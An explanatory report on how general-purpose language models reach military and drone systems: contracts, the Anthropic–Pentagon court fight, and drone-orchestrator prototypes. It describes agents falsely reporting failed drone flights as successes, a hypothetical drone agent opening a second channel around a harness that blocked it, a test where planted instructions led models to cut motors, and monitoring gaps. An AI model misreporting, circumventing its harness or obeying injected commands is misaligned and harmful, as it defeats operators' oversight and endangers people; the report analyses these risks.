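# Military and drone use of general-purpose AI models, and what it means for the risk from AI agents

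## The claim and the places a model can occupy in a weapon system

General-purpose AI models are programs that companies train on large collections of text, code and images, then sell for almost any task a customer can describe. The best known are OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. Each is essentially a language model that responds with text or commands to other software, and most can also take images as input. In July 2025, all four companies signed contracts with the US Department of Defense worth up to $200 million each. By then, drones that could finish an attack without a pilot steering them had already been used in combat in Ukraine.

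A widely repeated claim links these two developments: the models that people use at work, and that have misbehaved in tests, also fly drones and run weapons. Vivian Dong of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a group that helped journalists sue for the contracts, made a careful version of this claim in September 2026. In The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, Dong said that "the same technology we saw autonomously hacking websites on the open internet" now informs decisions at the Defense Department. OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their models hacked into other companies' networks during tests. But informing decisions is very different from steering an aircraft, and the popular version of the claim often ignores that difference. How much of the claim is true depends on what "the same" means and on which part of a weapon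 system the model occupies.

### Three meanings of "the same model"

In the strictest sense, two users have the same model when they run identical files, which contain the numbers, often many billions of them, that make up a trained model. If the files are identical, a fault that a tester finds in the public product is very likely present in the military one. But instructions, tools and settings can change how the model behaves. In *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control*, Ramos Silva and Burke (2026) had commercial models fly small drones, and they entered Grok 4.20 twice, once with its step-by-step reasoning switched on and once with it off.

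A looser sense covers an adapted version from the same model family. A developer can keep the name Claude or GPT for a model it has trained further for one customer, for instance to decline fewer military requests. According to The Intercept, the 2025 contracts refer to "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for uses that include intelligence analysis and autonomous systems. Evidence about the public model still applies to the adapted one, but less strongly, and outsiders can rarely tell how much less.

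In the loosest sense, "the same" means only the same kind of technology, neural networks that learn from data, which covers nearly everything. The article that quotes Dong also mentions a New York Times report on fully autonomous drones. It connects the drones to the language-model companies through Nvidia, whose chips ran the drones' software and also helped Anthropic and OpenAI grow. A shared chip supplier gives no reason to expect that a drone's target finder would share a fault with Claude.

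Dong's word "technology" fits all three senses. The contracts promise the military access to the companies' best language models, so the claim about decisions is plausible at least at the level of the model family. That article supports the claim about drones in combat in the loosest sense at most.

### Five jobs for software

Software can do at least five separate jobs in a weapon system that includes drones, and these jobs differ most in how quickly the software must respond.

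| Job | Time to respond | Where the software runs | What suits the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the aircraft stable | Milliseconds | On the aircraft | Conventional control code |
| Recognising objects | Tens of milliseconds per image | On the aircraft during an attack; on servers for recorded footage | Small vision model |
| Sequencing commands for one or more vehicles | Seconds | Ground computer or data centre | Language model, or a fixed script |
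| Suggesting targets and plans to staff | Minutes to hours | Headquarters servers or data centre | Large language model, fed by vision models |
| Office work | Hours to days | Data centre | Large language model |

The autopilot keeps the aircraft stable by estimating its position and attitude and correcting the motors hundreds of times a second. No language model is nearly that fast. In tests by Ramos Silva and Burke, the median time per turn ranged from 0.6 to 3.1 seconds depending on the model, with no upper limit on how long a turn could take. An autopilot that makes 200 corrections a second would make 120 in the 0.6 seconds the fastest model typically took to answer.

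Object recognition allows more time, but still too little for a model in a distant data centre. Live video has 30 or more frames a second, each with millions of pixels. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* is a think-tank study based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officers and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. It reports that Ukrainian firms train small vision models on small datasets and run them on cheap chips, in modules that are usually smaller than a bar of soap. Such a module could lock on to a target about 1 km away in combat and up to 2 km away in good conditions, compared with 300 metres for earlier versions. Some reconnaissance drones carry a more powerful onboard computer, Nvidia's Jetson Orin. The models are small partly to save money and battery power, but the Ukrainian defence ministry's developers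 also found that several specialised models analysed drone footage more accurately than one comprehensive model. A model on the aircraft also keeps working when jamming cuts the radio link.

A language model can take part in commanding a drone by sequencing its actions, which means turning an instruction such as "fly 60 metres north and land" into the steps arm, take off, go to this point and descend. A model that carries out a task over many steps, by calling tools and reacting to the results, is an agent. The software around it, called the harness, gives the model its tools, carries out its commands and can block them. In the system that Ramos Silva and Burke built, the harness sends the model the written mission and a description of 98 tools. The model responds with a tool call, a server checks the call against limits on altitude, speed and area, and the autopilot executes it. The result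 goes back to the model as text, and the loop repeats until the model reports that the mission is finished. The model gets no other information about the aircraft. It runs on a laptop or in its provider's data centre, and the drone carries only its autopilot and a small computer that relays messages. Software of this kind that directs several vehicles from a single order is called an orchestrator. A script can also do much of this work, so the fact that a drone followed a sequence of commands doesn't prove that a language model wrote them.

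Software that suggests targets and plans provides decision support. It sorts information or drafts options, and a person acts on them. This work involves a lot of reading and gives a large language model time to process it. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) tested whether models could work out which social media accounts belonged to one person and whether that person was of interest. The typical case held about 37,000 words, which would take an analyst about two and a half hours just to read. Claude Mythos Preview delivered a full assessment in about 11 minutes. Because the posts were simulated, the test is better evidence of the model's speed than of its accuracy on real people. In a companion test on real photographs, the best model's median error in guessing where a picture was taken was 37 km, which may tell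 an analyst which city to search but is too imprecise for aiming.

Office work covers reports, supply tables, translation and, less obviously, engineering, so code that a model writes as office work can end up inside a weapon. In another of the Anthropic tests, models wrote guidance software for a simulated drone and revised it over twelve launches, using the flight log and camera images they received after each one. Claude Opus 5's software hit a parked, brightly coloured car on 80% of launches, but its hit rate across all nine settings, most of them harder, was 20%. The models worked on the code only before each launch, and the finished software steered the drone in flight.

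### One strike, from order to attack

Suppose a brigade commander orders the staff to stop the trucks that supply an enemy artillery battery at night. Planners often divide such a task into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, and assess.

A language model may have more influence on who is attacked than any software aboard a drone, even without controlling an aircraft, if an officer chooses from the options it lists. Suppose a language model at headquarters processes a week of intercepted messages and patrol reports and proposes three stretches of road to search. An analyst picks one, and a reconnaissance drone flies there. Its autopilot keeps it steady while a vision model detects vehicles and sends their coordinates to a digital map. The language model then drafts options for the attack, with routes, available drones and nearby buildings, and an officer approves a strike on one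 truck.

Next the operator types an order sending two drones to a waiting point, with the second kept in reserve. An agent converts the order into take-off, waypoint and hold commands, and the harness rejects one waypoint outside the permitted area. When the first drone is over the road, the operator studies the camera picture and locks on to the truck. Jamming then cuts the link, so the drone can no longer reach a model in a data centre. Such a model would fly the drone poorly even with a perfect connection, because a drone closing at 20 metres a second covers 12 to 62 metres during one typical model turn. The vision model and the autopilot complete the approach alone. Anthropic describes the same hand-over on current Ukrainian first-person-view drones (flown by a pilot through the drone's camera), where the operator locks on to the target and onboard vision flies the last few hundred metres.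 Afterwards the reserve drone films the road, and a language model writes up the result for the staff.

If the operator instead sends the drone up the road to attack any truck it finds, without first locking on to a target, the drone becomes an autonomous weapon, even if the aircraft, autopilot and vision model are the same as before. The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, chooses and attacks targets with no further action by a person. The definition also covers weapons that an operator watches and can override, as DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reported. A drone has a human in the loop if a person must approve each attack, as the officer and operator did in the first version, and a human on the loop if it chooses a truck and attacks unless a supervisor stops it. If the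 link is down, the supervisor can't stop the attack, so the drone has no human on the loop either.

These categories depend on the operator's role in choosing the target and hardly at all on technical sophistication. The Congressional Research Service (2026) makes this point about the US definitions and notes that no agreed international definition exists. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* cites the Israeli Harpy, a drone of the early 1990s that found and attacked radar emitters, as arguably an autonomous weapon, decades before today's language models. It also describes the Altius, a drone that its maker, Anduril, advertised with an operator on the loop, although the company's chief executive said in 2023 that a person still made the final call on each engagement. US policy requires what the Department of Defense calls "appropriate levels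 of human judgment", and a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered a rewrite of the directive that sets this policy.

Planning software fits this scheme badly. In the first version of the imaginary strike, the drone was not an autonomous weapon because a person selected the truck. It would still not be one if the officer had approved forty targets in ten minutes from a list that a language model compiled. According to Just Security, it is unclear where such planning agents would fall under the Pentagon's definitions.

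### Malfunction, misuse and misalignment

When a drone with AI somewhere in its chain of command does harm, the cause matters, because the remedies differ.

A malfunction is a failure to do what the user asked and the developer intended. For example, language models have no clock, and when Ramos Silva and Burke asked models to hold a simulated drone in the air for about ten seconds, only 26 of 110 trials came within two seconds of that. Of 124 flights that failed, the models reported 62 to the operator as successes. In 28 of those 62, the false report traced back to the researchers' own server, which had often returned the word "success" when it had only accepted a command. The fault can therefore lie in the software around the model as well as in the model itself, and better engineering can remove much of it.

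In misuse, the reverse case, the model does what its user wants, but the user should not have had its help. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a small group of probable freelancers in Russia who used Claude to write software for a swarm of kamikaze drones. Their design put a small language model on each drone to choose between attacking, observing and returning, alongside a vision model that they had trained on Ukrainian combat footage. The system could select targets, including people, and order detonation with no human in the loop. The group tested the code in simulation and loaded some of it onto real circuit boards, but Anthropic does not report any flights. Claude helped write the software but was not the model meant to run on the drones. Account bans and filters address this kind of harm, but more reliable models do not and may make it worse.

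Misalignment means that a model pursues aims, or uses means, that its developers and users did not intend. The example for a drone has to be partly invented. An agent is told to photograph a bridge, the harness rejects the waypoint because it lies outside the permitted area, and the agent opens a second control channel that bypasses the harness. The design by Ramos Silva and Burke has this gap, and they acknowledge that their server does not check commands that another program sends directly to the autopilot. The agent in the example understands its order, serves a legitimate user and makes no technical mistake, but it treats the boundary as an obstacle to get around.

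Some events fit more than one of these categories. In a prompt injection, an outsider hides an instruction in text that the model will read. Ramos Silva and Burke planted an instruction to cut the motors of a simulated aircraft, and set the server to require a one-time code as confirmation. Models that kept following the planted instruction returned the code and cut the motors. The outsider is misusing the system, but the attack works only because the model obeys the wrong person.

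### What each kind of evidence can establish

Contracts and court records can prove that a company agreed to provide access to its models, on what terms and for how much money, but not what a particular unit did with them. Even the terms need careful checking. Two of the documents that The Intercept obtained indicated that the Defense Department had asked OpenAI to minimise its models' refusals, but both parties said that these were drafts released by mistake and that the final contract had no such provision.

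Ramos Silva and Burke scored 27 flights of real drones commanded by a language model, and 25 passed. All took place inside a netted cage with a three-metre ceiling, a speed limit of two metres a second, and a safety pilot holding a kill switch. This demonstration shows that a language model can command a real drone, but it didn't test whether one could do so under fire.

Wreckage is the best evidence of which chip, camera and vision model a drone carried, though investigators can identify the vision model only if they get past the encryption. It may not reveal which mode the operators had chosen. After a 2021 United Nations report on Kargu-2 drones in Libya, analysts and the Turkish manufacturer disagreed about whether the weapons had acted autonomously, and Just Security concludes from such disputes that technical capacity alone does not settle the matter. Wreckage also cannot rule out that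 a language model on the ground sent the drone its commands. A drone of the kind flown in the cage would leave behind an autopilot and a radio relay, but no trace of the model.

Controlled experiments show how a model behaves under documented conditions. Researchers can give eleven models the same mission, repeat it, and compare each model's own report with the flight recorder data, which no army is likely to let them do in a war. But the researchers choose the conditions, and results for a public model apply to a military one only to the extent that the two are the same in one of the stricter senses.

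## What contracts and court records show

Contracts and court filings prove that the US armed forces have versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok. For Claude, they also show how the military version differs from the public one, because Anthropic and the Pentagon have spent most of 2026 in court.

### The 2025 agreements

Defence and intelligence agencies were using Claude in 2024, well before the Pentagon signed with all four companies. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a group of models that Anthropic reserves for national security customers, on partner companies' platforms. Judge Rita Lin listed these facts as undisputed in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), her ruling in one of Anthropic's two lawsuits against the government.

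The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) awarded the four contracts. In July 2025, it said the awards would help it develop "agentic AI workflows", so agents were part of the plan from the start, and it named warfighting, intelligence and business systems as places to use AI (CDAO, 2025). The $200 million ceiling for each company doesn't show how much the department spent.

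The Intercept sued for the contracts and received more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. The companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", in areas from logistics to "warfighting". Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies machine learning in war, told the outlet that the companies had signed up to build "autonomous systems" long before they spoke of firm limits on autonomous weapons. Her reading goes further than the published wording, which is the same in all four contracts and only lists "autonomous systems" as a problem area, alongside cybersecurity. An autonomous system can be a supply truck or a survey boat as well as an armed drone. The phrase shows that the Pentagon wanted help with autonomy, but the prototypes in its drone-swarm contest are much better evidence of what that help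 involves.

Each contract also provides for the company and the Pentagon to exchange information. The companies can receive test datasets built around military tasks, briefings on operations and threats, and the Pentagon's plans for adopting AI. They can use the briefings to guide what they develop and release, so military needs may influence the public models as well as the adapted ones. The companies advise on the Pentagon's plans, report on how their models perform, and forecast the risks of their next models. Google also agreed to brief officials on how adversaries use AI. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, objected to the forecasts because a company that assesses its own product has a conflict of interest. She would rely on independent assessors.

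In February 2026, an amendment to OpenAI's contract extended its models to classified networks. The amendment allows OpenAI's engineers to help government staff set up and use the software in "warfighting support settings". These include the combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US operations in a region or a field such as cyberspace. The amendment also has a section headed "System Oversight", which the government redacted in full. The documents released about Google and xAI contain no such section. However, the government had not yet handed over those companies' agreements for classified networks when The Intercept published, which is a more likely explanation than a lack of oversight.

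### The clause on "minimal refusal rates"

Developers train their public models to decline some requests. When a user asked the consumer version of ChatGPT to help prioritise targets for drone strikes, it refused, so a targeting staff could hardly use that version. According to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, a version of the contract in the release, labelled P00003, requires OpenAI to deliver "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models for national security that "have minimal refusal rates".

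OpenAI and the Pentagon call this document a draft. OpenAI's spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the company never agreed to the language and rejected it when the department proposed it. Some evidence suggests the document was final. The Intercept had asked for final contracts only, and none of the documents it received is marked as a draft. In a separate paper dated 6 February and signed by both sides, OpenAI accepted an expanded version P00003. When the outlet asked whether the document with the clause was final, the Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon said it was the signed and executed contract.

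Hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the outlet to disregard that answer. Days after that, the lawyer said the document was not the final version and that the correct one would follow, but gave no firm date. A draft and a final text can carry the same version number, so the 6 February signature does not show which wording OpenAI accepted. Only the executed contract could show that, and neither side supplied it to the outlet.

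OpenAI says, however, that the Pentagon did ask for a model that rarely refuses. That doesn't show whether the Pentagon received one, and OpenAI could supply such a model without a contract requiring it. The February amendment for classified networks keeps the heading about testing and refining Mission Models, but the government blacked out everything beneath it. A Pentagon spokesperson said that the phrase "minimal refusal rates" appears in no active contract with OpenAI, but other wording could have the same effect.

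Khlaaf takes the phrase to mean a model with few safeguards or none. A customer such as an army or an agency that studies dangerous diseases can also want fewer refusals because its ordinary work involves questions that would look alarming coming from a member of the public. In 2025, for example, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic then worked with its partners to make the model usable for the agency's work, according to the federal court for the Northern District of California.

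### The two uses Anthropic would not permit

By January 2026, the Pentagon's terms for using Claude were already less restrictive than those for the public. They allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. The two prohibited uses were mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

The dispute over those two prohibitions began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the department's internal AI portal. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into all its contracts for AI services.

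Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a different reason for each prohibition. He said Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. This argument comes from the company that trained and tested the model, and it would hold even if every use the Pentagon had in mind were legal. On surveillance, Amodei argued that existing law did not account for what AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended.

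The weapons prohibition was also narrower than it seemed from the public dispute. It did not cover decision support, so an analyst could ask Claude to suggest targets for an officer's approval without breaching either prohibition.

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February. If Anthropic still refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that shuts a company out of sensitive military systems. The department might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. OpenAI signed its amendment for classified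 networks the same day.

Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Under Secretary Emil Michael sent Amodei a draft contract and wrote that they were "very close here". On 5 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

Michael had also written the four-page memorandum that justified the designation. In it, he warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation, that the company wanted an approval role in operational decisions, and that its leaders had questioned a use of Claude during active operations. In later declarations, he based the second claim on a December 2025 meeting at which, he said, Anthropic's leaders said that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to a prohibition. He based the third on a remark by an unnamed Anthropic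 executive to a software supplier. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use of Claude.

The federal court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a Claude model once it is on the Pentagon's systems, and cannot see what users type. The model does not change by itself, and an update requires a whole new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it in operations. In the lawsuit, the government backed away from its claim about backdoor access and conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model.

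These facts also mean that Anthropic cannot help if something goes wrong with Claude Gov. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt. Anthropic cannot read the scores, and the monitor cannot stop the model. If an agent built on Claude Gov began to work around its instructions, the Pentagon or a contractor would have to notice and stop it.

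### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had based the designation on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. The federal court in Northern California heard the challenge under section 3252, a defence procurement law. Only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, could hear the challenge under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. This account comes from CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology trade association that joined a brief for Anthropic.

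The two laws define a supply-chain risk in nearly the same way. Both definitions begin with sabotage and the malicious insertion of an unwanted function. Section 3252 adds acts that "otherwise subvert" a system, and it covers only acts by an adversary. The 2018 law adds acts that "otherwise manipulate" a system, and much of the litigation in Washington concerned the word "manipulate".

Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on 26 March at a preliminary stage, but on 8 April the appeals judges refused to suspend the Pentagon's "supply chain risk" designation while they considered the case. According to Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, they reasoned that Anthropic faced "a relatively contained risk of financial harm", while suspending the designation would have meant judges managing the military's supply of AI during a war.

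Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim in her final ruling on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the definition in section 3252. She concluded that the government did not really fear sabotage, mainly because of its own conduct. Hegseth had threatened to treat Claude as essential to national security days before the designation, and Michael kept negotiating afterwards. The government also discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model. According to news reports that Lin cited, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun to deploy Mythos.

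Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief for the government in the Washington case, objected to Lin's ruling. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that she gave too little weight to the uncertainty an army faces when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its product. His objection does not depend on the supplier planning sabotage, and similar reasoning prevailed in Washington.

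On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Pentagon in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. In the passages reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic's First Amendment Claim Against Department of War Rejected* (2026), Katsas relied on Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude. He wrote that those restrictions had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked, and that the argument over the overseas operation had left the department unsure whether Claude would perform when needed. Katsas read "manipulate" to mean operate or control, with no requirement of bad intent. As CCIA quotes the opinion, the test was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

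Katsas acknowledged that an overly constrained model might shut down and cause an operation to fail, and that an unconstrained one might end up "hallucinating inappropriate targets for lethal military force". The majority held that weighing these dangers was the job of the president and the defence secretary, and that Hegseth had done so within the law. It did not decide which danger was greater.

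Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the meaning of the statute. She acknowledged that a person can "manipulate" a doorknob by turning it, but the other words in the statute's list describe hostile acts, and she thought "manipulate" should be read in light of them. On her reading, the law covers "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means", so it would not cover an openly negotiated restriction. She also warned that, under the broad reading, a contractor would become a supply-chain risk merely because it was willing and able to enforce a restriction that the department considered unreasonable.

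Different statutory wording can explain why the courts disagreed about the designation, but not why they disagreed about free speech. Both had to ask whether Anthropic's advocacy had caused the government's action. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the majority's answer, which rests on the order of events. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, and the Pentagon still gave it a contract in July 2025. Amodei published a long essay on AI weapons in January 2026, and the Pentagon went on negotiating. The Pentagon acted only after Anthropic rejected the contract term. Lin gave more weight to the government's own written justifications, including Michael's complaint that Anthropic had been "increasingly hostile" in the press. The sequence is good evidence that the refusal set off the dispute, but it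 explains less well why the government went beyond ending a contract and banned all business between Anthropic and military contractors.

The two courts also seem to disagree about whether Anthropic controls what Claude does for the military. Lin called the Pentagon's usage policy a purely contractual limit that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce, whereas Katsas pointed to restrictions inside the model. Both can be right, because a developer trains a model to refuse some requests before delivering it and cannot adjust that tendency afterwards, while the contract may prohibit uses that the model would not refuse. It is much less clear how often Claude Gov refuses. The CDC case, which the government raised repeatedly in its California briefs, involved the commercial version.

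On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless it does, the September decision lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them, even though Lin found the wider ban on business with Anthropic unlawful.

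### Which models run on which networks

The Pentagon's unclassified and classified networks have had different models at different times. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) describes the unclassified networks. The main accounts of the classified networks are *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) and *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

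| Model | GenAI.mil (unclassified) | Classified networks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic) | Never added | In use before the dispute; Pentagon removing it in 2026 |
| Gemini (Google) | Since December 2025 | Agreement announced May 2026 |
| GPT (OpenAI) | Since 31 August 2026 | Contract amendment in February 2026; agreement announced May 2026 |
| Grok (xAI) | Since 31 August 2026 | Agreement with SpaceX, xAI's owner, announced May 2026 |

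GenAI.mil is open to more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors, and 1.3 million people used it in its first five months. Its models are approved for sensitive but unclassified data. The Pentagon presents the OpenAI version, ChatGPT Mil, as a tool for documents on planning, policy, logistics and administration, which is mostly office work.

It is less clear how far GenAI.mil supports agents. In July 2026 the team behind the platform was teaching sailors at Pearl Harbor to build agents. Yet in September an official with access told Vincent that they could not build agents on the platform, and that it offered no way to connect other software to the models. The official also said that at home, with a paid Claude subscription, they could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. This is one person's anonymous account, but it is a reason to treat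 the 2025 announcement of "agentic AI workflows" with caution, because the Pentagon can have the best models and still lack the harness that would turn them into agents.

Michael said the Pentagon had made the mistake of relying on a single model on the classified networks. The agreements it announced on 1 May 2026 were meant to end that dependence. They were with seven companies: OpenAI, Google, SpaceX, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia and Reflection, a start-up that makes open-weight models. Seven suppliers does not necessarily mean seven language models in use, since Microsoft and Amazon are also the military's cloud providers and Nvidia mainly sells chips.

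The Pentagon described the purpose of all seven agreements as "lawful operational use", close to the wording that Anthropic had rejected. OpenAI says it still kept its own limits. Evans told The Intercept that the signed agreement rules out three uses of OpenAI's technology: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. It is puzzling that the Pentagon accepted this list, which is slightly longer than Anthropic's, on the day it blacklisted Anthropic for insisting on much the same limits.

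A likely explanation is that OpenAI's limits give way where the law permits a use. The Intercept concludes that the agreement allows anything the government considers legal. If so, the limit on weapons adds little, because US policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". He was a competitor who had just lost the same customer, so his criticism is weaker evidence than the puzzle itself. The full text of the agreement would show whether this explanation is right. Even by OpenAI's own account, its models are allowed to suggest targets if a person makes the decision.

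On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work done on Claude had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. The 180 days that the chief information officer had allowed in March had already run out. The work on Maven, Palantir's system for intelligence and targeting, had moved months earlier. Michael said Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found Grok much faster than both. He was a central figure in the dispute and had a strong reason to call the change a success, so his figures are more useful than his praise for the new models.

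The speed of that change limits how long any finding about a military model stays useful. A test of Claude Gov from early 2026 would be of little use for judging the model an analyst on Maven used by September, even if the screens, data and procedures around it had stayed the same.

### What the records leave out

Even a model's developer may not know how soldiers used it. The Intercept reports that when Bloomberg asked Amodei whether Claude had played a part in a US airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he did not know. This is consistent with Lin's finding that Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts. Anthropic has no log to disclose, so evidence that Claude helped in operations in Venezuela or Iran has to come from officials and journalists.

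The four agreements of 2025 are also only one way that models reach the military. Defence contractors build Claude and its rivals into their own products. When Michael complained that Anthropic had questioned a use of Claude in active operations, the terms at issue were in Anthropic's contract with a prime contractor, a company that supplies the Pentagon directly and brings in other companies. The Intercept did not sue for contracts of that kind, so a language model could be part of a command system for drones without appearing in the 400 pages.

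The government redacted the parts of the documents that matter most for assessing the risk from agents. It removed the descriptions of deliverables added as the project grew, so the documents do not show whether it asked the companies for tools that act or only for tools that advise. It also removed OpenAI's oversight terms and the current description of the Mission Models. Product names such as Claude Gov and ChatGPT Mil indicate that the military's models belong to the same families as the public ones, but the documents do not show how the model files differ.

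## Prototypes that put language models in command of drones

An orchestrator, which directs several vehicles from a single order, is the closest publicly known system to the popular idea of a chatbot flying drones. The Pentagon's 2025 contracts only listed "autonomous systems" as a problem area. Six months later, a prize contest gave much more detail about what the Pentagon wanted such systems to do.

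### The Orchestrator contest

On 13 January 2026, the Pentagon offered up to $100 million in prizes for an "Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator". Three organisations launched the contest: the Navy, the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which continues part of an earlier programme to field thousands of cheap drones. According to the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026), the software must turn a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into "machine execution" and work with many types of vehicle. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, the warfare group's director, wanted commanders to use plain language instead of "clicking through menus or programming behaviors". The notice does not mention language models, but they are the obvious technology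 for interpreting freely phrased orders.

Companies could join only before the first phase, and any company that fails a phase drops out. The guidance quoted in Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* gave the chosen companies ten days to prepare, followed by harder phases over about six months. ThePrint's *Anthropic made pitch in $100 million autonomous drone swarm contest* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, describes five phases, beginning with software alone and moving later to live vehicles. Later phases also add "target-related awareness and sharing" and ultimately "launch to termination", which The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* takes to include attacking the target. Translating orders is therefore only the first part of what the Pentagon wants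 to buy.

No results are public from a six-month contest that should have ended in the summer. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026), based on a department announcement of 19 November, reports that the results will come out when the contest is complete. In the announcement, the department did not name any winners or remaining competitors, or explain why the contest was taking longer than planned.

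### From a spoken order to machine commands

One of the sample orders in the guidance for companies, "place crafts 1-5 in echelon left", is fairly easy. In that formation each vehicle sits behind and to the left of the one in front, so the software has to identify five vehicles, choose a spacing and calculate five positions.

In another sample order, the commander tells the vehicles to hold position, save their batteries and "wait for further tasking unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". The competitors have not published how their systems would handle this, but the way other language-model systems command drones suggests a likely sequence. Speech recognition first turns the order into text. The language model then looks up which vehicles the commander means and where Line Bravo runs on the digital map. It writes an instruction for each vehicle in the format that the vehicle's software accepts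 and sets up a rule to watch for the threat. Vision models and radar then report what they detect, and ordinary code compares the positions with the line, so the language model doesn't have to run while the vehicles wait.

| Part of the order | Possible machine instruction | What the order leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hold position | Stay within 10 metres of the current coordinates | How far a vehicle may drift |
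| Save the battery | Land the quadcopters and idle the boats' engines | Whether a drone that has landed is still holding position |
| A threat | Any object that the sensors label hostile | Which objects count, and how certain the label must be |
| Crosses Line Bravo | The object's position is beyond the line on the map | Whether an aircraft high above the line counts |
| Unless | Stop waiting | What the vehicles should do next |

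Under the guidance, the software also has to work with an intermittent radio link, and it may eventually have to run without access to a data centre. It must show operators accurately whether they can still reach the vehicles, "preventing false assumptions of control". A company that offers its model only through its own data centre would struggle to meet a requirement to run without one, but a contractor that holds the model's files could install them on a computer near the vehicles.

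### Who entered, and for which part

Bloomberg reported, relying heavily on anonymous sources, that all four companies that signed the 2025 contracts were involved in at least one bid.

OpenAI took part through other companies. The Pentagon selected two bids from defence technology firms that listed OpenAI as their AI partner, one of them led by Applied Intuition, which makes autonomous vehicles. Two people told Bloomberg that OpenAI's technology would only translate commanders' voice commands into digital instructions, and would not operate the swarm, connect to weapons or have authority over targets (*OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial*, 2026). The submission itself placed OpenAI's technology in "mission control".

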